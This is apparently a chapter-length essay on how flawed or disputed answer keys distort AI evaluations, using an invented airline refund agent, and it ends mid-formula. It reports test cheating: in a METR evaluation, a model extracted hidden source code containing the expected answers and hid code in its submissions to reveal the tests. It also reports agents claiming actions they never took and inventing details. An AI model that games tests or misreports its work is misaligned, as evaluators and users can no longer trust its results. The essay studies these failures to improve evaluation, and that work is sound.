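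One cause of shared mistakes is a shared source, like the booking record that misleads both the agent and the person who checks its work. In *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, Vasquez (2026) tested programs that assign subject labels to scientific documents, first against labels from the same routine indexing that had supplied their training data, and then against independently verified labels. Micro-F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of right labels that the program assigned, and 1 is perfect. For the finest categories, it fell from about 0.54 to about 0.03. The programs had learned something about the documents, since their rankings of possible labels still held some information, and part of the fall may reflect different labelling conventions. Even so, a buyer who saw only the 0.54 would have been badly misled.

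Another cause is that a model has already seen the answers. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, a model must fix a reported problem in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a particular parameter name, though the task description did not. The model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's published release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

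### Audits of four answer keys

Errors in published answer keys are far more common than the 5% in these examples. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Princeton also mentions requests that were impossible because they referred to past dates.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly higher across models on the 26 clean tasks than on all 50. Among the reliability measures, predictability improved most, especially calibration. An agent that solves a task confidently looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. For example, if an agent is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, but the key is wrong on 20% of tasks, its measured accuracy is 74%. The agent is perfectly calibrated but appears to have a calibration error of 16 points.

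Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the clean tasks, which their formulas may explain. An agent that gives the same answer in all five runs gets a perfect consistency score whether the scorer marks all five right or all five wrong. Robustness is one accuracy divided by another, and a faulty answer key lowers both. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the answer key, because removing 24 tasks also changed the mix of tasks.

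OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to remove flawed tasks from an earlier benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500. It later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One task's tests required a function with a specific name, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that repaired three faults.

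The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. Still, at least 82 tasks are flawed, about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 without prior knowledge of them, the highest possible score without such knowledge would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

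OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later that year, withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated these tasks, a researcher made the final decisions, and 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers per task also reviewed the flagged set and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken.

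*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set by one person, who found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are too lax, which a model can pass. Without the tasks where that was the main fault, OpenAI's figures drop to 23.3% and 24.7%. One person's forum post is weak evidence by itself, but this one roughly agrees with OpenAI's count of unfair tasks.

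Mathematics benchmarks can contain errors too, even though their answers don't depend on anyone's coding style. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research institute, with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, the total was higher. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, dated 12 June, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

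*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) calls the errors small but critical. On the corrected set, all models scored higher, while their ranking stayed similar. The formula for independent errors predicts this pattern, because a faulty answer key lowers every good score but keeps the order. A buyer could therefore have relied on the old key to learn which model is better at mathematics, but not how often a model is right.

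### Correct work rejected and wrong work accepted

Most of the errors found in these audits made scorers reject correct work. Developers have an incentive to look for such errors because each one lowers their model's score. They study their model's failures and complain when the answer key is wrong. Errors that make a scorer accept wrong work don't show up as failures, so developers won't find them this way.

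OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro shows how easily reviewers can miss such errors. The AI-assisted review found that the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks was tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4%. No other category of fault differed as much between the two groups. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the first filter had passed.

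On τ-bench, the scorer may compare only the final state of the database, so an agent can pass after misinforming the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases. The three researchers work at Amadeus, a travel technology company. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, four times each. GPT-5 then acted as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. It read each conversation and checked whether the agent:

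- followed the policy
- described the policy correctly
- reported data accurately
- did what it claimed to have done
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions

Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the successes broke at least one of these requirements. On airline tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 60% to 44% once the researchers excluded such cases, and Mistral's fell from 40% to 9%. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action after the customer had confirmed it but never carried it out. Mistral miscalculated refunds and invented flight details. Counting these cases as successes can also change a ranking. On retail tasks, Mistral did better than Kimi on the official score (68% against 61%) but worse on the stricter one (16% against 27%).

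The researchers read all 131 suspect airline successes themselves and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. The false alarms included harmless differences of wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". This check covered only the cases the judge flagged, so nobody knows how many bad successes the judge missed. The stricter score also counts every violation equally, although a misquoted rule may do no harm.

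The benchmark produced some accidental successes. The simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent had no chance to act, and the scorer counted the unchanged database as correct.

Rechecking only the requests where the agent and the clerks' labels disagree can make the score less accurate. Suppose the agent and the labels are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 requests, and they make the same mistake on 30. They disagree on 40 requests, so the agent scores 96%. A supervisor rechecks those 40 and finds that the agent was wrong on 20 and the labels on the other 20. When she corrects the labels, the score rises to 98%, although the agent is right on only 95% of requests. The 30 shared mistakes are among the 960 requests she didn't recheck. A random sample of 200 of those requests would include about six of the mistakes.

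### What a label record should hold

A label that consists only of "correct" or "incorrect" gives a later reader no way to trace such errors. The airline could keep a record like this for each request that its clerks judge:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and label | Request 4417, partial refund after a downgrade: $180 due |
| Who judged | Clerk 12, who had not seen the agent's decision |
| Evidence | Passenger's message, booking record and boarding record |
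| Instructions | Refund policy of 1 September 2026; labelling guide, version 3 |
| Date | 21 October 2026 |
| Confidence | Medium, because the boarding record gives two seat numbers |

Knowing which judge labelled the answers matters most when the judge may make the same mistakes as the system being tested. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors begin, states that a separate instance of Anthropic's Claude labelled each failed run. Each instance received a written protocol, a list of fields and one finished example. The instances rated their confidence as high for 38 records, medium for 55 and low for 2. Because the paper names Claude as the judge, a reader who wants to use the labels to test another Claude model knows to check some of them independently.

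The evidence entry should also record the order in which the judge saw the material. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they read the automated analysis. This makes their labels more independent than those in *TRAJDEBUG*, where the models' analyses were provided with the rest of the material.

Recording dates and versions keeps scores comparable after a correction. Epoch AI still publishes the first version of FrontierMath beside the second, so anyone quoting a score can state which answer key it is based on. If the airline changes its refund policy on 1 November, the recorded policy versions will show which labels the clerks have to redo.

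## When experts disagree about the right answer

In the invented figures for the airline, the refund agent did worst on requests that cited a bereavement or serious illness, with 140 wrong decisions out of 500. Each of the 140 counts as wrong because a clerk decided otherwise. A second clerk might have agreed with the agent on the same request. The airline can't interpret the 28% error rate until it knows how often its clerks agree with one another.

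### Why two clerks decide differently

Sometimes experts disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Suppose a passenger cancels his 20 March flight because his grandmother died on 3 March, and the policy covers deaths in the month before the flight. One clerk misreads the date on the death certificate as 3 January and rejects his claim, but changes her mind as soon as her colleague points to the date. Rechecking removes slips like this, which are the plain errors in answer keys described above.

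In other cases the question is underspecified. A passenger cancels after the death of her partner's mother, and the policy covers "immediate family" without defining it. Two clerks read everything carefully and disagree about whether the term includes in-laws, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The airline can settle this by defining the term. If a request lacks a fact, the airline can ask the passenger for it.

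The hardest disagreements persist even when the facts and the wording are clear. Suppose the policy lets clerks refund a non-refundable ticket "on compassionate grounds", and a man cancels because his father is in hospital and expected to recover. One clerk would give the refund, believing a son belongs at his father's bedside. The other would allow exceptions only for deaths, because other passengers end up paying for the refunds. Rereading the file won't settle this, because the clerks disagree about what the airline owes people.

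The airline's records don't show which of these caused a split verdict, but the supervisor could usually tell from the clerks' written reasons.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two clerks decide the same 100 bereavement requests without seeing each other's answers:

| | Clerk 2 grants | Clerk 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk 1 grants | 70 | 10 |
| Clerk 1 refuses | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each clerk grants 80% of requests, so they would often agree even if they ignored the files and decided at random at that rate. Both would grant 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would refuse 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the clerks cover. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

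κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each clerk granted half the requests, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. A low kappa can therefore result from a lopsided mix of cases as well as from poor judgement, so readers also need the raw agreement rate. Even trained professionals with written criteria can score low. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, in which major depression had a kappa of only 0.28.

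### How far professionals agree about AI output

HealthBench is a large test of AI answers to health questions. Physicians read a conversation and the AI's reply, then judge whether the reply meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually two verdicts per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is a little under 0.4.

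Only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on the ones in between. Borgohain and Mariathas then used tags that physicians had assigned, in a separate process, to part of the data. The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when nothing was uncertain. For example, if 20% of the clear cases split, 39% of the unclear ones would. The odds were no higher when medicine itself had no settled answer.

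That last result is surprising, but perhaps physicians can agree that a reply should admit doubt even when they don't know the answer. Criteria about hedging had the lowest rate of disagreement, 19.2%, and criteria about asking for more context had the highest, 30.0%. The finding gives the airline a reason to collect missing facts from passengers before it convenes a panel. It should not expect too much from this, because the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

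In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare unlabeled pieces of work in their own field, some by AI systems and some by human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two graders of the same pair agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time. Graders who chose at random and never called a tie would agree 50% of the time, so the professionals' agreement was about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect. The team did not report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because its grades have three ordered levels, although weighted versions of kappa exist for such grades.

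Some of this disagreement reflects taste, since graders also considered style, format and appearance. Graders agreed most often about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a person's. An agreement rate measured on last year's systems may therefore overstate how often experts agree about this year's, because they find it harder to agree when the comparison is close.

Professionals disagree about each other's work too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time, but only 48% of the time on one borderline type of abnormality.

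### A hospital that tested five AI tools

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, observed a large American hospital as it learned how such disagreement affects claims about accuracy. For 11 months in 2019, they followed 23 managers in its radiology department, nearly all physicians, as the managers decided whether to adopt five AI tools. One tool estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, one outlined brain tumours, two looked for breast cancer, and one sorted chest X-rays by urgency. The researchers sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 formal interviews.

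The managers began with the published figures, which were excellent. Most were AUC values, the discrimination scores described earlier, which here measured how well a tool told diseased patients from healthy ones. The bone age tool scored 0.989 out of 1, and one of the breast cancer tools beat radiologists by 0.11. The managers then asked who had supplied the labels, and the credentials reassured them. For example, four radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience had made the diagnoses for the chest tool.

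Then the hospital ran its own pilot studies, with labels from its own experts, and all five tools disappointed. To find out why, the managers shifted their attention from who had made the labels to how they had made them. Radiologists who read mammograms for one breast cancer tool's evaluation had seen only the current image, so that they and the software would be compared on equal terms. In ordinary practice a radiologist always looks at the patient's earlier images, and leaving them out would be malpractice. The other breast tool used two cropped ultrasound pictures and ignored the clinical facts that a physician would consider. The labels captured what Lebovitz and colleagues call "know-what", the experts' recorded verdicts, but not "know-how", the working habits by which experts reach them.

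The managers also found reason to doubt their own standard. One said about bone age, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." Several accepted methods exist for outlining a brain tumour, and they give different outlines. When the group projected one of its own reference outlines on a screen, they argued at length about how each of them would have drawn it. In the chest study, the managers relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" to suit their own use, which changed how many patients the tool would move up the queue.

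The hospital still took three of the five tools further. Its existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that even a flawed tool might improve on it, and the hospital hoped the bone age tool would help in the same way. Mistakes by the chest tool seemed tolerable as long as it missed no urgent case, because a radiologist would still read every image. The future of the two breast cancer tools was less clear, because nobody could say whether their benefits outweighed their errors.

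Uncertain labels may not fully explain the poor pilots. The mammogram tool also disappointed, even though its developers had built it on biopsy results, which are much better evidence than an opinion. The hospital judged it mostly against one radiologist's reading, so some of its apparent errors may have been the radiologist's. Images from a new hospital may also differ from those a tool was trained on, and five cases in one department can't separate these causes.

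### Correct according to whom?

Many people who grade AI systems assume that a right answer exists and that judges sometimes miss it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues, whose scheme Borgohain and Mariathas apply to HealthBench, call the scatter in professional judgement "noise". Some of it comes from judges who are consistently strict or lenient, and some from judges who react differently to particular cases. On this view the remedy is to use more judges, because their random errors cancel out, but errors that judges share do not. If the airline has taught all its clerks the same misreading of the law, ten clerks will make the same mistake. And for some questions, such as the age of a child's bones, the hospital could check its radiologists' opinions only against one another. A defender of this view can answer that a truth may exist even where nobody can check it, and that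 scatter does harm anyway, because two passengers with identical claims get different refunds. The airline can measure that scatter without knowing which refund was right.

Others hold that in fields with no outside test, "correct" means what qualified people agree on. But different groups of qualified people can agree on different things. Suppose 60% of all competent clerks would grant the hospital-visit refund. A panel of three, deciding by majority, would grant it 65% of the time. Two such panels would reach opposite decisions 46% of the time, compared with 48% for two single clerks. Larger panels disagree less often, but two panels of 25 would still disagree 26% of the time. A supporter of this view could reply that a request that divides clerks 60 to 40 has no consensus and hence no correct answer. That is consistent, but it removes the hardest requests from the agent's score.

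A third group would keep the disagreement in the label. Borgohain and Mariathas point to researchers on data labelling, among them Basile and colleagues, who want evaluations to model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. The label for the refund would then be "60% of clerks would grant it". An agent that refused would lose little credit, but it would lose nearly all of it if 98% of clerks would grant the refund. One objection is that a passenger cannot receive 60% of a decision. Defenders can answer that the airline would use the percentages to score the agent and to find requests that a person should decide. A more serious objection is that the percentages preserve the judges' faults. If a third of the clerks distrust foreign death certificates, an agent that does the same earns a third of the credit. Defenders can answer this only by bringing in a rule from outside, such as a ban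 on discrimination. The method also needs many judges per case. If 90% of physicians would pass a reply, two graders chosen at random will still split on it 18% of the time, and their record will look the same as one from an evenly divided case.

Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, goes further and denies the assumption behind the first position. In his view, the true target that a learning system is supposed to match does not exist in the world "as a universally accessible object". He proposes "democratic supervision", in which subject experts, engineers and laypeople all contribute labels, each partial and inaccurate, and no contributor has the final word. One objection is that a truth can exist even if nobody can see all of it. Yang's own test case was finding bicycle lanes in street photographs, and a city's planners know where they painted the lanes.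 He also reports that his system came close to a hidden structure in an artificial environment, which he could know only by comparing the system's results with that structure.

Yang's qualifications partly answer this. He says people can choose to make the assumption even where a target physically exists, for example when they start a project with no idea what the right answers look like. He also defines each inaccurate label as capturing part of an underlying target that may be impossible to define. Read this way, his claim is mostly advice on how to proceed when no source deserves automatic trust. That advice fits the dispute over compassionate grounds better than it fits the case of the misread death certificate.

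The fourth answer is to let an authority decide, without trying to establish the truth. A supervisor or a written procedure settles split requests, and the decision counts as correct. People who disagree deeply can still accept a ruling and act on it, and anyone can look up who made it. But a ruling can be wrong, and the person who makes it may have an interest in the outcome. For example, a supervisor responsible for the refund budget is a poor judge of whether the agent refuses too often. The usual safeguards are appeals and outside authorities. Vasquez, whose programs scored so differently on routine and independent labels, suggests also testing the system against several sources of labels and publishing every result, so that readers can see how much the score depends on the authority.

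### When the scoring rule moves the result more than the system does

Sometimes nobody disputes what a system did, and the result still depends on what the scorer counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. METR worked out the length of task that Sol completes half the time under three rules:

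| What happens to a run in which Sol cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| It counts as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| It counts as a success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours on METR's tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Sol is behind Mythos Preview under one rule and possibly far ahead under another. The comparison is rough because only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement.

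Each rule suits a different purpose. A company that wants work done as instructed should count cheating as failure. That rule is less informative for someone worried about what Sol is capable of, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs is less neutral than it seems, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper limit of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work. Hardly anyone would defend counting the cheating as success, but a scorer who didn't notice it would do so.

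The airline has the same choice if its agent finds the clerk's decision in a case file and copies it. The refund is correct, but copying the decision doesn't show whether the agent can decide the next request. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the airline should settle its rule and tell the agent before the test.

### What a tribunal decided the chatbot's answer was worth

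In the dispute over Air Canada's chatbot, an outside authority overruled the company's own standard. The chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims made after travel. Under the airline's policy, the chatbot was wrong, as an employee later admitted, and the employees who then refused the discount were right.

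In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers considered whether the airline had taken reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights that would have cost 979.48 at the bereavement fare, and Rivers awarded the difference, 650.88, plus interest and fees. He found that the airline had to pay for the chatbot's error in describing the policy. A checker who used the policy as the answer key would have marked the airline's refusal of a refund as correct, but the tribunal reached the opposite result.

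Authorities also depend on the evidence they are given. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never filed them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of the bereavement fare, and Rivers accepted Moffatt's account of a telephone call that put the fare at about $380 a flight. A better-prepared airline might have won. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a legal mailing list, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The invented airline can't treat the ruling as settled law, but it can still ask whether its answer key should include promises made to passengers on its own website.

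### What a reliability claim can mean here

Where experts disagree, the airline can claim that its agent agrees with a stated procedure at a certain rate. Readers can judge that rate only if they also know how well a competent person does under the same procedure. Some medical benchmarks already collect the human figure. *LiveMedBench* (2026) calculated how well two physicians agreed with each other before assessing its automated grader. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians judge the same replies separately. It compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two differed.

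The airline could do the same with its 500 monthly requests about bereavement and illness. Two clerks decide each one separately, and a supervisor settles their differences. A third clerk and the agent then face the same requests, and the airline counts how often each matches the result:

| | Both clerks agreed (400 requests) | Supervisor decided (100 requests) | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third clerk | 385 (96%) | 55 | 440 (88%) |
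| Refund agent | 310 (78%) | 50 | 360 (72%) |

The airline can now interpret the agent's 140 errors. On the 100 requests that divided the clerks, the agent did about as well as a person, so its 50 departures from the supervisor's rulings are weak evidence against it. The other 90 errors were on requests where two clerks, working separately, had reached the same decision. The third clerk departed from that decision only 15 times on those requests. Disagreement among experts accounts for some of the agent's errors, but most of the gap between the agent and a clerk comes from requests that clerks find clear.

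A claim based on these figures could read:

In October 2026, the refund agent's decisions on requests about bereavement and illness matched those reached by the airline's procedure in 72% of 500 cases. In that procedure, two clerks separately apply the policy of 1 September 2026, and a supervisor decides when they disagree. A third clerk matched the procedure's decisions in 88% of the same cases. Where the first two clerks agreed, the agent matched them in 78% of cases and the third clerk matched them in 96%.

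Suppliers will be tempted to shorten this to "as good as a clerk" once the figures get closer. That claim needs a margin, fixed in advance, for how far the system may fall short of a clerk. In the clinical reasoning benchmark, an automated grader could qualify if the 95% confidence interval of its score included the physicians' average. A small sample widens that interval and makes the test easy to pass.

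## When right answers arrive late, selectively or never

The airline's clerks judged all 500 requests about bereavement and illness, but few organisations can do this for every case once a system is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the lack of good ground truth as a barrier to checking whether a released system still works. Labels may come late, cost too much or never exist. Labelled cases can also differ from the rest, so the refund agent's error count can be misleading as well as incomplete.

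### Delay

Suppose a thief guesses a booking reference and claims the refund for another passenger's cancelled flight, and the airline's AI agent pays him. The airline finds out three months later, when the real passenger asks for her money. Until then, its records show a correct payment.

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and months or years for insurance claims.

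When errors are discovered late, recent performance looks better than it is. Suppose the agent makes 100 wrong payments every month. The airline has found 20 of them by the end of the month of payment, 35 by the end of the next month, and 50, 70 and 90 by the ends of the three months after that. On 1 December it therefore knows of 90 errors from July, 70 from August, 50 from September, 35 from October and 20 from November. The number of known errors falls by more than three quarters from July to November, although the agent made 100 errors in each of those months.

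The airline can correct for this if it knows how quickly errors usually surface. If 20% appear in the first month, the 20 errors known for November imply about 100 in all. Solozobov warns that this works only while the reporting pattern is stable and the early labels are typical. If thieves started targeting passengers who rarely check their accounts, only 10 errors might surface in the first month. The airline would then estimate 50 wrong payments when there were still 100.

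### Selective labels

Some labels never arrive. Suppose the agent refuses 4,000 requests over three months, and 400 of those refusals are wrong. One in eight of the wrongly refused passengers appeals, and a clerk corrects the decision each time. The airline therefore records only 50 errors, or 1.25% of refusals, when the true figure is 10%.

Labels are selective when a decision determines which cases get labeled. Here the agent refuses, so the case gets a label only if the passenger objects.

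*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-attack prediction, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the selective labels problem in machine learning. Medical researchers had long studied a related problem, verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, the tested patients are a poor sample for measuring how well a diagnostic method works. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same difficulty in courts, which see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases him.

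Appeals alone provide very little information about the true error rate. Suppose 150 rightly refused passengers also appeal, so that clerks reopen 200 files and reverse 50 decisions. Nobody has checked the other 3,800 refusals. If all of those were right, 50 of the 4,000 refusals were wrong, or 1.25%, and if all of them were wrong, the total is 3,850, or 96%. Statisticians say that such data only partially identify the error rate, because they restrict it to a range.

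Further assumptions narrow the range. If passengers who didn't appeal were wrongly refused no more often than those who did (25%), at most 1,000 refusals were wrong. The airline needs stronger assumptions to get a single figure, such as the two in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). The first is that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case has a label is unrelated to its right answer. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label.

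With those assumptions, the airline could predict the missing labels from the fare, the reason for the claim and the passenger's language. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes one such method, reject inference, which fills in applicants' missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains why such adjustments fail when the selection depended on something nobody recorded. A passenger who knows the law is more likely to appeal and perhaps more likely to have a valid claim, but the booking database doesn't record whether passengers know the law.

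Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing labels. If a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and the court sees what those defendants do. Defendants whom every judge would detain still have no labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess the accuracy of either people or machines on cases without labels. An airline that replaces 40 clerks with one AI agent loses most of this variation, since the same agent decides every case.

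### Complaints, ratings and reversals

The airline's clerks reversed 25% of the refusals they reviewed on appeal. Recorded errors make up 1.25% of all refusals, but the true error rate is 10%. A manager could quote the 25% figure to criticise the agent or the 1.25% figure to praise it.

Changes in the number of appeals are just as hard to interpret. If the airline adds an appeal button and twice as many people appeal, known errors rise from 50 to 100, even though the agent is no worse. If the agent starts to write more persuasive refusals, fewer people appeal and the agent appears to improve.

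Appeals can also mislead an airline about who is affected by its errors. Suppose 100 of the 400 wrongly refused passengers are frequent flyers, and a quarter of them appeal, while only one in 12 of the other 300 does. Each group then accounts for 25 of the known errors. The airline would conclude that frequent flyers make up half of the wrongly refused passengers, when they make up a quarter.

Ratings are weaker evidence than appeals. Suppose one in four of the 400 wrongly refused passengers clicks thumbs-down, and so does one in six of the 3,600 rightly refused. Only 100 of the resulting 700 thumbs-down ratings (14%) come from wrongly refused passengers. A refusal picked at random already has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a thumbs-down adds little information. In workshops that Rao and colleagues report, participants expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy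 users would answer them. Others may not report a problem because it takes too much effort or because they don't know they can.

For these reasons, a measure can be good at revealing failures but bad at comparing systems, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues. Two airlines can't learn which of their agents is better by comparing complaint rates, because their passengers, policies and complaint forms also differ. Solozobov adds that such signals lag by days or weeks and also vary with seasons, staffing and policy changes. Complaints are still worth reading, because a single one can reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought to test for.

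### When the decision changes the outcome

A decision can also change the result that people later use to judge it. Suppose the agent flags a refund claim as possible fraud and asks the passenger for a certified copy of a death certificate. She is honest, but the refund is only $120 and the copy is expensive, so she gives up. The airline records the abandoned claim as prevented fraud, so the agent seems to stop more fraud when it demands more documents.

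The agent's decisions also affect later requests, for example when passengers learn which phrases get a refund. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* combines this effect with missing labels. When a lender publishes a new scoring rule, the applicants and their behaviour may change, and the lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. If it trains its next model on those people alone, its training data come from a group that its own rule selected and may have changed.

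The recorded outcome can be a substitute for the one people care about. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call such a substitute a proxy label. For example, a model may predict the cost of a patient's care because nobody can observe her medical need directly. Enrolling her in a treatment programme can raise her costs while improving her health, so a hospital that measured need by cost would conclude that the programme had made her sicker.

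Guerdan's team recommends tracing how the data were produced before using them, including who made each decision and what information they had. For the airline, an abandoned claim is a proxy for fraud, and a reversed refusal is a proxy for a wrong refusal. The reversal is the better proxy because a clerk has at least looked at the file.

Sometimes a prediction can never be checked against an outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. The study uses ordinary scoring for patients whose outcome is certain. For the others, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened and treats them as imperfect.

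Even an observed outcome may not show whether a decision was good. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), researchers studying insurance-claims decisions could not build a credible answer key, because experts are expensive to consult and their judgements vary. They also argue that a key made of outcomes would measure the wrong thing, because outcomes depend partly on luck. For example, a refund agent that skips the identity check gets a good outcome by luck if the customer turns out to be the genuine account holder.

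### Random audits

The direct remedy for selective labels is to choose some cases at random and have a person judge them, whatever the agent decided and whether or not anyone complained. The airline's clerks already review all 200 appeals. Once the deadline for appeals has passed, the airline also sends them a random tenth of the other 3,800 refusals. They should find about 35 errors among these 380 files. Each of those errors stands for ten, because each file had a one in ten chance of selection:

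estimated errors = 50 × 1 + 35 × 10 = 400

Without the weights, the airline would count 85 errors in 580 files and report an error rate of 14.7%. The weights count each error 1/π times, where π is the probability that its file was selected. A wrong refusal with a one in ten chance of selection therefore adds ten to the total one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds one. This holds whatever made passengers appeal or stay silent, because the airline draws the sample. The method requires that the airline know the selection rates and that none of them be zero. If clerks never audit refusals under $50, the estimate leaves out every error among them.

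At ten minutes a file, the 380 extra reviews take a clerk about 63 hours. Chance in the sampling could still put the estimate off by about 105 errors in either direction. The audit also finds only the errors in the sample, so about 315 passengers remain wrongly refused. Payments need a separate audit.

An audit costs far more when the label is an outcome instead of a judgement. A clerk can reread a refused claim, but a bank has to lend to a rejected applicant to learn whether they would repay. If it lent $5,000 each to 200 applicants it would normally reject and 30% repaid nothing, it would lose $300,000 before interest. A court could hardly release defendants it considers dangerous just to collect data.

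Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the same weights to decide which cases a person should review. Their method holds the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen level, say 20%. A clerk reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random 5% of those above it. Each error the clerk finds moves the threshold by

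change = η × (1 − π − α) / π

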